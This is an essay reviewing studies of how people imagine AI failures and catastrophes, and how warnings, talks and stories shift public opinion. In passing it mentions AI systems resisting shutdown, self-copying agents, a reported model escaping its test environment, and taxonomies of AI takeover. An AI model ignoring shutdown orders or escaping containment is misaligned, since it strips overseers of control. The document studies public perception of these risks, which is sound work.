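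Shell is the usual example of scenario planning. It was the first company reported to have used the method, and its quick response to the 1973 oil crisis drew other companies to it. By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies said they used it. This history shows that the method was popular more than that it worked, because firms whose scenarios did not help had little reason to advertise it. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, mention a field study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and made more profit, but point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use them.

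The best psychological case for scenarios comes from Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*. He had business students forecast quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share and put a range around each forecast. People usually make such ranges too narrow. The students' ranges were wider after they had worked with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Schoemaker attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed and extreme futures seem more likely than they are and so offsets the overconfidence that had kept those futures out of the range.

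Schoemaker and Tetlock therefore describe much the same mechanism but disagree about whether it helps. It can help when people estimate a single quantity. If a student comes to see both a price war and a boom as more likely, her range for next year's profit margin widens at both ends, which breaks no rule of probability. But when people judge a list of mutually exclusive futures, they raise the probability of each one, and the total exceeds 100 per cent. Widening a range helps only someone whose range was too narrow. Tetlock's foxes, who already doubted themselves, changed most, while the hedgehogs, who most needed wider ranges, changed least.

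Even the wider ranges are in doubt, because Schoemaker had no comparison group. Kuhn and Sniezek included one in 1996 and found that psychology students who had read one or more scenarios became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of things like the murder rate in Chicago. The students in the two studies also differed in how well they knew their subject, which may partly explain the different results.

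At workshops for American transport agencies, Phadnis and colleagues asked shippers, carriers and government planners whether the agency should make each of a list of investments, such as a highway or a rail line, and how sure they were. The agencies told these experts that their advice would feed into a thirty-year plan. Within each type of organisation, the researchers randomly assigned each expert one scenario to read and discuss in the morning. In the afternoon everyone saw all the scenarios and how each investment had fared in them.

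Confidence did not change overall. At a workshop at an ocean port, it averaged 0.811 before and 0.814 after, on a scale where 1 is certainty. Yet the experts there changed about 70 per cent of their individual judgments, and those at a state transport department changed 55 per cent. Experts tended to favour an investment more if it was useful in the scenario they had read, and less if it was not. They also came to prefer more flexible ways of making some investments. These workshops had no comparison group either, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice.

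Planners defend scenarios by saying that they encourage a preference for flexibility, and Tetlock's results don't contradict this. The other changes are harder to reconcile with that defence. Nobody asked these experts how likely their scenario was, but the one they happened to get still changed their advice about thirty-year investments. Planners can refuse to give a scenario a probability and still act as if it had become more likely. Scenarios can therefore prepare an organisation for a future it had ignored while also leading it to spend too much on that future.

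Replacing scenarios with pure forecasting would not solve this. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews expert judgment, statistical models, prediction markets and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing each other's. It finds that all of them have fundamental weaknesses when the event is rare, and that scenario planning is problematic too. Forecasters also can't estimate the chance of an AI failure that nobody has described, and Montgomery and Nelson say that methods built on probabilities keep attention on problems people already know about.

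Some of the harm may be avoidable. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues gave some forecasters scenario training that encouraged them to imagine new futures but warned them against predicting too much change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare success among attempts to train people out of their biases. Adding up the probabilities takes a minute and would have caught the 158 per cent for Canada, though it would not have shown which probabilities the foxes should lower.

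## Two studies of which AI failures people foresee unprompted

Tetlock chose the futures his experts had to think about, so his exercises could not show which ones they would have thought of on their own. Two studies from 2026 used open-ended questions about what could go wrong with AI. In one, Americans named ways an everyday chatbot could fail, mostly mistakes they could see in its answers. In the other, students in Budapest described the worst future with AI they could imagine, mostly scenarios from films.

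### Failures of an everyday chatbot

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 kinds of failure in generative AI, which produces text and images. Some appear in the system's answer, such as a hallucination, where it states something false as fact. Others start with the developer, who may collect personal data without consent, or with a user who spreads false news. The researchers wrote two short scenarios for each kind of failure, 24 in all, about an invented chatbot called Waso, and drew many of them from reported incidents.

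Each scenario had two versions. One described only the use, such as being bored and asking Waso for the addresses of fun places nearby. The other added the failure, in this case Waso replying with an address and a real person's name, email address and phone number. In August 2025 the researchers randomly assigned each of 960 Americans one version of one scenario, so about 20 people saw each version. People who saw only the use named something that could go wrong and rated how likely it was. People who saw the failure rated how likely it, or something like it, was to happen in the real world. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

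This design can separate people who don't think of a harm from people who doubt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one of the 20 people who saw just the request for addresses mentions leaked personal details. If 16 of the 20 who read about the leak call it likely, most people consider a leak likely once they hear of it but don't think of it themselves. If only three call it likely, people in the first group may have thought of a leak and dismissed it. The two groups' likelihood ratings can't be compared directly, because people who saw only the use rated whatever failure they had come up with.

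When participants had to come up with a failure themselves, 27.8 per cent named poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7 per cent named hallucination. Few mentioned malicious use, careless data collection, developers hiding a system's limits, or uses that developers had not foreseen, although the researchers had written scenarios about all four. Malicious use and careless data collection are also common in public reports of AI incidents.

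Participants who read about a failure mostly believed it. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays against their teacher's instructions rated this very likely, but only one person gave that rating to a chatbot summarising an article as gibberish. Participants tended to give their highest ratings to misuse by people, though they had not named this most often. Li and colleagues suggest that people name the failures they have experienced themselves and rate the ones they see in the news as likely. This is consistent with the sample, in which 93 per cent already used generative AI.

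The gap is clearer in the consequences people described. In most scenarios, the two groups' most common answers overlapped. For example, people cooking for a friend with a nut allergy worried about injury whether or not they had read that Waso's recipe contained nuts. In ten of the 24 scenarios, the most common answers did not overlap, and those ten included all five scenarios about the collection or quality of data.

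| What the user asks Waso for | Failure added in the other version | Most common consequence, use only | Most common consequence, with the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of fun places nearby | It gives a real person's contact details | Wasted time (8 people) | Exposure of personal information (10) |
| Ideas for a long weekend | It mentions that the user has not travelled for months, which the user had not told it recently | Wasted time (18) | Loss of control over personal data (7) |
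| Proofreading of an article about a female chief executive | It changes "she" to "he" throughout | Trouble at work (7) | Stereotyping (6) |

Mentioning a nut allergy makes the harm obvious, but mentioning weekend plans doesn't make people think of stored personal data. Similarly, a question about AI on the power grid will probably make people think of a blackout, but may not make them think of agents that copy themselves onto other computers.

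The survey probably understates how well people can imagine AI failures. It asked for only one thing that could go wrong, so a participant who named hallucination may also have known about data collection. Most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which, as the researchers point out, may have discouraged people from thinking of malicious users. On the other hand, the question prompted participants to consider what could go wrong, and people don't get that prompt in their ordinary work. The sample was also unusual, since 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults. To catch participants who let a chatbot write their answers, the researchers included an instruction, hidden in white text, to mention an AI tool that does not exist.

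An earlier survey described risks in the abstract, and people thought most of them unlikely. Li and colleagues think their own participants gave higher ratings because the scenarios were concrete. Concrete detail can also make people overestimate how likely something is, as it did with Tetlock's experts. But many of the failures in Li and colleagues' scenarios had already happened somewhere, so "likely" was often the right answer.

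This makes the survey a poor guide to belief in catastrophes, for which there are no past incidents. It covers everyday harms, and among the worst are an allergic reaction and a vet's chatbot wrongly recommending that a dog be put down. No scenario involves an AI system resisting its operators. When the researchers sorted people's answers, they put problems of alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what people want it to, in a leftover category for generic failures. The same design would work for the electricity company. Half the participants would read that AI agents maintain the grid's software, and the other half would read this and also that the agents ignored an order to shut down.

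### Fears in people's own words

Larger surveys with open questions suggest that a minority think of AI catastrophe unprompted. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, 57 per cent of whom rated the risks of AI for society as high. When asked why, these people most often answered that AI erodes human abilities and connections, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*. According to a summary by New Space Economy (2025), 17 per cent of them gave reasons to do with control over the technology, 11 per cent malicious use and 9 per cent job losses. That 17 per cent is about one in ten of all American adults, but "control" could mean anything from weak regulation to machines that don't follow instructions.

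In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its own AI system interview users of its chatbot, Claude, about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers people in 159 countries. According to AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, 6.7 per cent, or more than 5,000 people, raised a risk to humanity's existence, while 16.3 per cent feared that people would lose the ability to think for themselves and 13.0 per cent feared malicious use. The respondents had chosen to use Claude and to talk to it about AI, so the share of other people who would raise an existential risk could be quite different.

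These figures count people who mention a catastrophe. They don't show how many of them could describe one.

### Ready-made scenarios from films

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology or worked in computing. Half of the interviews took place in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, whether or not it was likely. They asked separately what the student really expected, so a student could describe a robot war in detail without having to defend it as a forecast.

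When students described bad futures, they talked about uprisings, rule by machines, and people with nothing left to do, and many mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. About a third at some point named a film instead of describing the future; one student's entire answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were brief and vague. Students hoped for better hospitals or for robots that would do the washing-up, and most imagined a world much like the present one with less housework. More than half said that the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap", which they attribute more to a shortage of stories about good futures than to unwillingness to imagine them.

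Many of the bad futures students described came from science fiction, even among students who avoided the genre. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked it, but 50 brought it up before anyone asked about it. Eight students said it had not influenced their views, but seven of them had mentioned it unprompted. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it.

Few students took the films as predictions. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others saw some truth in it but expected real problems of control or dependence on machines to be milder than on screen, reasoning that film-makers need conflict to attract an audience. The interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, but students typically placed the very bad futures 100 to 200 years from now.

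Students interviewed in 2021–22 often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future. By 2024–25 that assumption had largely disappeared, which gave students some reason to doubt their own sense of what was far off. The later students relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI systems. Some thought rapid progress had made science fiction more believable, while others thought using chatbots had shown how exaggerated it was.

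A few students had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more optimistic about AI. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may also dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot.

The interviews can't show how common these patterns are, because the sample was small and came from one city. The study also included no one untouched by popular culture, so it can't prove that films caused the gap. Bad futures may be easier to describe because one thing going badly wrong is enough for a disaster, while a good society needs many things to go right at once, and because the students had little practice in designing societies.

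### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had complained about the same films in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing people mentioned was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argued that people who start from these films go wrong even when they know the films are fiction.

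Part of Yudkowsky's argument is that storytellers choose events that make good stories. He takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who notes that hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win against robots. Stories also leave out probabilities, because a novelist has to decide what the hero is carrying, while a forecaster can say that she doesn't know. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent.

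He also argues that people who start from a film skip most of the work of gathering evidence for its scenario. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If singling out one specific future took 100 bits, the first 98 would only narrow 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to a shortlist of four. Someone who opens by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has put that future on the shortlist without evidence. The figures are only illustrative, but the starting scenario matters because people who begin with robot armies go on to discuss who would win, and never consider the many other ways an AI system could be built or could behave.

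A film can affect what people imagine even if they don't believe it. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but Yudkowsky writes that people treat the plot like a historical case from another planet: "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available." The students in Budapest fit this description well. One said that she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not expect anything like them.

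Scaling a plot down does not answer Yudkowsky's objection. A student who makes the robot war smaller and moves it to the year 2200 is still thinking about a robot war. If the real danger is a different kind of event, scaling down will not lead the student to it. And if AI is safe, the student may still be worrying too much.

His advice to avoid fiction altogether is harder to accept. Richard Clarke's worry about aircraft came largely from Tom Clancy's novels. That is one success, picked in hindsight from a very large number of thrillers, but it suggests that fiction can help people think of real dangers, provided somebody then looks for evidence elsewhere.

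Yudkowsky's argument also counts against dismissing AI risk as science fiction. A danger doesn't become more or less likely because it appears in a film. But someone's worry about it can be weaker evidence, because the worry may come from the film.

### Can people imagine an AI catastrophe?

In the interviews, students with no technical training described an AI catastrophe within minutes, and had much more trouble imagining AI going well. This contradicts the claim that people cannot imagine such a catastrophe. In terms of the four steps to accepting a catastrophe, the possibility had occurred to the students and they had some picture of it.

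It is less clear how detailed a picture people have. The longest negative answer that Vicsek and Pinter quote describes cities in flames, people running from robots, and survivors in small communities, but not how the machines came to power. The mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman have met the same difficulty in policy debates, where the question "but how?" keeps coming up. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, mainly to answer that question.

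They sort these futures by whether a state, an institution, an individual, the AI system itself or nobody intends the killing. In the machine uprisings that the students described, the AI system wants to harm people. The themes that Vicsek and Pinter list include neither mass killing by a government or a lone attacker using AI nor an extinction that nobody intended. Some AI researchers also think that rogue AI gets too much attention. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society that add up. Another thought the misconception was to expect AI to destroy humans at all.

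Li and colleagues' results suggest that people may miss the less familiar routes to catastrophe, since their participants overlooked failures that left no trace in the chatbot's answer. But a privacy leak is much less serious than a catastrophe, and nobody in the Budapest study had to describe a disaster that no film had shown. An interviewer could test whether people miss these routes by asking a student for a second catastrophe after the one in *The Terminator*, or by asking what the machines did in the week before the war.

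### Playing down the risk

People who can picture an AI disaster may still push it out of their minds. Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, expected to find this in interviews with 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. They took the idea of denial partly from research on French adolescents who used cannabis. The adolescents played down danger by blaming it on a stigmatised group, trusting their own ability to manage it, or comparing it with risks that others accept.

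Each participant read one of three invented disasters. In one, an AI system called EnergizeAI takes over the power grids of five countries in 2032. Two weeks later, an error in its predictions overloads several power plants, and the system starts diverting electricity away from the cities. Engineers need a week to switch it off because stopping it by hand would destroy parts of the grid. In the other stories, a bank's algorithm blocks the accounts of poor customers around the world, and an AI system leaks medical and financial records. Participants rated eight statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree) before the story, after it, and after a related newspaper headline.

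| Statement | Before | After the story | After the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my well-being | 4.67 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| Companies that develop or use AI need stricter regulation | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

The participants showed little denial from the start, since they already agreed strongly that AI threatened privacy and needed regulation. In the interviews, Meier and colleagues found less outright denial than they had expected and more of what they call resigned acceptance. People knew about the risks but thought that AI was coming anyway and that nothing they did would matter, and one of them asked, "Why expend the effort?"

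The changes in the ratings are weak evidence. The study had no comparison group, and demand effects are likely, since every story was alarming and participants answered the same questions three times in a short period. Meier and colleagues acknowledge this. The averages also fit 12 people rather than 13, so one set of ratings seems to be missing. Larger experiments with comparison groups are a better guide to how warnings affect readers. The table lists the four statements for which Meier and colleagues report a significant change. The statement closest to catastrophe, that AI poses no real threat to humanity, is not among them.

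The researchers also call some answers biased without showing that they were wrong. They count one participant's belief that AI would mainly benefit their work as optimism bias, but the belief may have been true. Calling a low estimate of risk "denial" requires evidence that the risk is higher than the person thinks, which the interviews could not provide.

Resignation can stop people from acting, however likely they think a failure is. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common resignation is. When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 48.9 per cent of participants named regulators and governments, 46.7 per cent named AI companies, and only 7.1 per cent named the general public.

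## Three tests of warnings and stories on the public

Campaigners and authors use headlines, talks and stories to make the public take AI catastrophe more seriously. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much each affects people, using large randomised experiments for headlines and stories.

Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so it is much easier to show that people have changed their estimates than that they have changed them too much. Some patterns would still be suspicious, such as readers raising their estimates after a story that contained no new evidence, or audiences always moving towards the speaker's view.

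### Headlines about extinction

Critics of extinction warnings say they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts, either all about threats to human survival, all about present harms or all about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

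In the February experiment, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each kind of problem. This wording mixes two things, since a person can think AI capable of destroying humanity and still think it very unlikely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this, and in later experiments asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

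| Rating by readers of extinction headlines | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
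| AI can cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Present harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Present harms are likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Present harms would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| Present harms would have a large impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects existed, testing all 69 at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives on average.

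Extinction headlines made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The difference was 0.28, equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers rating it one point higher and the rest not changing their rating. The only sign that the headlines distracted readers from present harms was a fall of 0.42 in May, which did not recur in the larger June experiment. Every group rated present harms as likelier than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. This holds for individual readers, but a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), says extinction warnings could still affect what governments fund and regulators attend to, which surveys of readers cannot measure.

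The experiments could hardly have detected readers who overreacted, because the same rise in a rating can reflect very different changes in perceived probability. The article's main text also gives no effect size for the perceived likelihood of an existential catastrophe, the question closest to a probability. In February, extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity for present harms, which those headlines did not discuss. This hints at general alarm, but it could be sensible, since a system powerful enough to threaten humanity could presumably do lesser damage too, and the effect was weaker in June. The researchers also asked about falsehoods unrelated to AI, a better check on whether alarming headlines make people more credulous in general, but the main text does not give the answers.

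Longer warnings can shift opinions more clearly, though not always about the subject of the warning. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little or no effect. To check that a text could change views at all, they gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards these readers thought less well of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning that the data were that many times more probable if readers had changed their view than if they hadn't. The result was inconclusive for readers' views on whether humans could lose control of AI.

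Hou and colleagues also found that readers had less faith in safety testing. However, they asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the reading. Their single question about society avoids that problem, but they analysed these 97 readers without a comparison group.

### Whether extinction warnings mobilise people

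Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believe. Campaigners also want people to act, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings are bad at this. They advise campaigners who want AI regulation to talk about jobs and children instead. They propose three psychological barriers:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die cling to their existing worldview and push the reminder away. The evidence comes from other fields, including conversations about cancer and research on advertising.
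- **Underestimating exponential growth.** People tend to guess too low when a quantity keeps doubling, and experiments have found this even among the highly educated. A scenario in which AI speeds up its own development may therefore feel unrealistic.
- **Lack of personal reference points.** People engage more with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

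Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these barriers operate for AI. The headline experiments count a little against the first barrier, because readers of extinction headlines did not dismiss the danger and on average rated it slightly higher. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also challenges their account because it changed public opinion. They reply that viewers could relate the film to Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. This answers the objection to the third barrier but not to the first, since a film about nuclear war reminds viewers of death at least as forcefully as a warning about AI does.

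Their own evidence is about attention and preference. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through several widely reported warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Extinction ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

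This method, called maximum difference scaling, only ranks messages against one another. A message about extinction could finish last even if it would lead 45 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and a message about jobs would lead 50 (these numbers are invented). Participants also predicted their own behaviour rather than actually signing anything, and their predictions may be poor.

A 2026 poll better supports the claim that belief does not lead to action. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely. Among all voters,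 one in 17 named AI, so those who expected extinction were hardly more likely than voters overall to treat AI as a priority.

These voters said extinction was likely but didn't take the last step. Some may think extinction is far off, or that voting can't prevent it, like the interviewees who asked why they should make the effort. Others may have said "likely" without much thought. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

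Telling people that a threat is close may not help either. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI capable of taking over jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the most distant one. This casts some doubt on the advice to talk about jobs, though the topic may still affect people even if the predicted date does not.

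Campaigners may be able to warn about both present harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 whose members recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk as they listened. One argument was popular with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with jobs, children and privacy, moved to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophe. Participants were not randomly assigned to different arguments, so the results don't show what effect this one had.

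Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the anger could instead lead to age limits for chatbots and little else.

These studies all score messages by how well they mobilise people, so they would not detect excessive public alarm. A campaign that picks messages this way will choose an exaggerated one over an accurate one whenever the exaggeration scores higher. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending this. They write that a teenager's suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are, because of the availability heuristic. They then recommend such stories to raise concern, however common the harm is.

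### A book talk at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues expected most people to dismiss some messages, including "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used those words as the title of their 2025 book, which argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the book to about 180 people at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

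Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event. In the main question, they asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

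The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares recorded the midpoint of each. Someone who went from 59 to 61 per cent would count as having gone from 50 to 70. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved to a higher one and six moved to a lower one.

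| How much people had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, and none of the self-described experts moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the point that systems trained on human writing may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. A simpler explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments, so the talk gave them no new evidence. Only two of the ten experts moved down, too few to show a trend. People also rated their previous knowledge after the talk, so some who were surprised by it may have decided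 that they had known only "a little".

The movement is very unlikely to be chance. If newcomers who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, the probability that all nine would go up is 1 in 512. But a sound argument, a charming speaker and a sympathetic crowd could each have produced those nine moves. To tell these apart, Kestin and Soares would have needed a comparison group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject or a talk by a critic of the book. Without one, they can't even rule out that people changed their answers because they were asked the same question twice in an evening. They acknowledge that social pressure may also have played a part, although the polling was anonymous.

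The audience was not typical of the public either. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was 50 per cent. A 2023 survey asked 1,321 AI researchers nearly the same question, without the clause about unimpeded companies, and their median was 5 per cent. Of the audience, 93 per cent already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than people who don't.

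Forty people answered the survey only before the talk and 24 only after it, and the main analysis leaves them out. If people who disliked the talk were less likely to answer a second time, that analysis would overstate the talk's effect.

Kestin and Soares take it as a sign of genuine learning that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. But successful propaganda has the same effect, so confidence can't separate the two. A rule of probability offers a better test. If H is the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and E is the event that the speaker makes a convincing case for it, then

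P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

A listener's estimate before a talk should be the average of the estimates she might hold after it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she starts at 50 per cent and thinks the speaker is equally likely to convince or disappoint her. If a convincing talk would raise her estimate to 70 per cent, a disappointing one should lower it to 30. If her estimate would rise whatever the speaker said, she is not responding to the quality of the case.

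At Harvard, nine newcomers went up and none went down. That alone is not evidence of credulity, because they all heard the same talk and a good talk would move them all in the same direction. To learn more, organisers could randomly send half of an audience to hear Soares and the other half to hear an equally skilled sceptic. If the first half went up and the second went down, at least one half would have moved away from the truth, whatever the truth is.

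### Vivid stories

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study, led by Tabi Ward, that tested whether a story affects people more than facts do. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. The story either followed a single victim or gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, and those with a single victim raised it slightly more (a coefficient of 0.06). Participants' ratings of how vivid the stories were accounted for most of this difference, and their sense of control over the risk explained almost none of it.

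The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only invented one. The others came from news reports. The researchers say in a footnote that vividness "can go too far", and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done this for nuclear power. They do not say whether raising concern is good, and their study can't help answer that because it measured concern, not whether the concern was proportionate to the risk.

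### The As-If Machine

A story about a stranger leaves readers to work out what the disaster would mean for them. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write disaster stories about themselves. A participant first answers questions about her daily life. The program then writes an opening in which the disaster reaches her. It also predicts how the disaster would affect her and turns that prediction into a plot, which she does not see. She continues the story in her own words, and whenever she pauses, the program suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore. People accepted about one suggestion in six. They supplied most of the feelings, while the program supplied most of the physical detail.

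In April 2026, 1,007 Americans took part in an experiment about science funding. Those using the As-If Machine wrote for six minutes about needing a specialist and learning that the wait was 14 months because cuts to government grants had reduced the number of doctors in training. In August, 894 people took part in a second experiment, in which the writing group spent seven minutes writing about an imagined cyberattack that disabled satellites and disrupted their day. Neither experiment was about an AI catastrophe.

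Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the writers with two other groups in each experiment. One group read a story on the same subject written by experts. The other used the same program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
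|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Reading an expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Psychological closeness | Writing on an unrelated subject | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Reading an expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Writing on an unrelated subject | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was almost the same in both experiments. When people rated from 1 to 9 whether they could see effects of a satellite attack on their daily lives, the writers averaged 7.9, readers of the expert story 7.0 and those who wrote on an unrelated subject 6.0. The method almost guarantees part of this gain. One item in the science experiment was "I can clearly imagine how cuts to scientific funding could affect me, personally", and the writers had just spent six minutes imagining that. But some answers do sound like discoveries. People realised how many services depend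 on satellites, and several noticed that they never carried cash.

Policy views changed a good deal on satellite cybersecurity and barely on science funding. Writers rated the personal importance of satellite cybersecurity at 83 out of 100, compared with 72 for readers of the expert story. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had settled opinions about science funding. American national news had mentioned it about 30 times as often as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in views on it. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing changed policy views by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert story, but it did not change the views of those who knew more.

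The two experiments measured policy views differently, which may explain some of the gap. Participants in the satellite experiment answered seven questions about importance, spending and voting, while those in the science experiment answered only two. One of those two asked how much American science had benefited them over the past decade, and a story about a long wait in the future gives them little reason to change their answer.

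Some participants did not believe the stories. One called the satellite scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and others said that a 14-month wait was unrealistic. Yet that wait was also one of the details people praised most often, and it helped some of them picture the cuts. The program could also get personal facts wrong, as when it suggested calling an aunt who had died.

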